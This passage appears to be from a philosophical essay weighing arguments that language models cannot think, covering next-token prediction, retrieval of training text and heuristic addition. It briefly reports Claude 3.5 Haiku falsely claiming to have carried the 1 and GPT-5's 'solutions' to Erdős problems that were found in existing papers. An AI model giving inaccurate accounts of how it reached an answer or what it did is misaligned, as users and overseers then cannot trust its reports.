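The first question comes from the comparison with neurons. A premise that fails it may still be true, since Churchland accepts that people may have no beliefs, but it would then apply to people as well as models. The second comes from Marr and from Block's machine, whose procedure was the reason to deny it intelligence. The third comes from the problem of imitation, and its answer may differ from one mental state to another.

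The argument that a language model can't think because it only predicts the next token needs a further premise. If the premise is that a complete lower-level description leaves no room for thought, it also rules out thought in people. The narrower premise that nothing trained to predict text can think doesn't apply to people, but it needs its own argument. Also, "predicts the next token" describes the model's task without explaining how the model does it. Whether a model has a mental state depends on which state is in question. Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably describe a toothache without feeling one. But its answer to a question about Dallas changed when researchers replaced its representation of Texas, so the answer depended on that representation. Whether such a representation is a belief depends on how else the model uses it.

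**"It retrieves training text."** This is a much better argument when the model is in fact retrieving. A pupil who recites a proof she has learned by heart isn't working it out, and we can say so without denying that she thinks at other times. Retrieval is a procedure that would produce the right words without any understanding of the proof. GPT-5's "solutions" to Erdős's problems, which it had found in existing papers, showed no ability to solve them. However, the argument applies only to what a model retrieves. Retrieval can't explain the translation of "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" from an article published that day, or a disproof of the unit distance conjecture when nobody had written one.

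**"It adds by heuristics."** People use heuristics too. Someone who sees that 36 + 59 is a little over 90 and must end in 5 has thought about the sum, so if using heuristics weren't thinking, much of what people do wouldn't be thinking either. Unlike next-token prediction, this explanation describes a procedure, and we can use it to predict which sums a model will get wrong. It shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 is false, but the model may still take the sum to be 95. To test that, we could ask the model how much change to give from 100, or tell it that the answer is 85 and see whether it objects.
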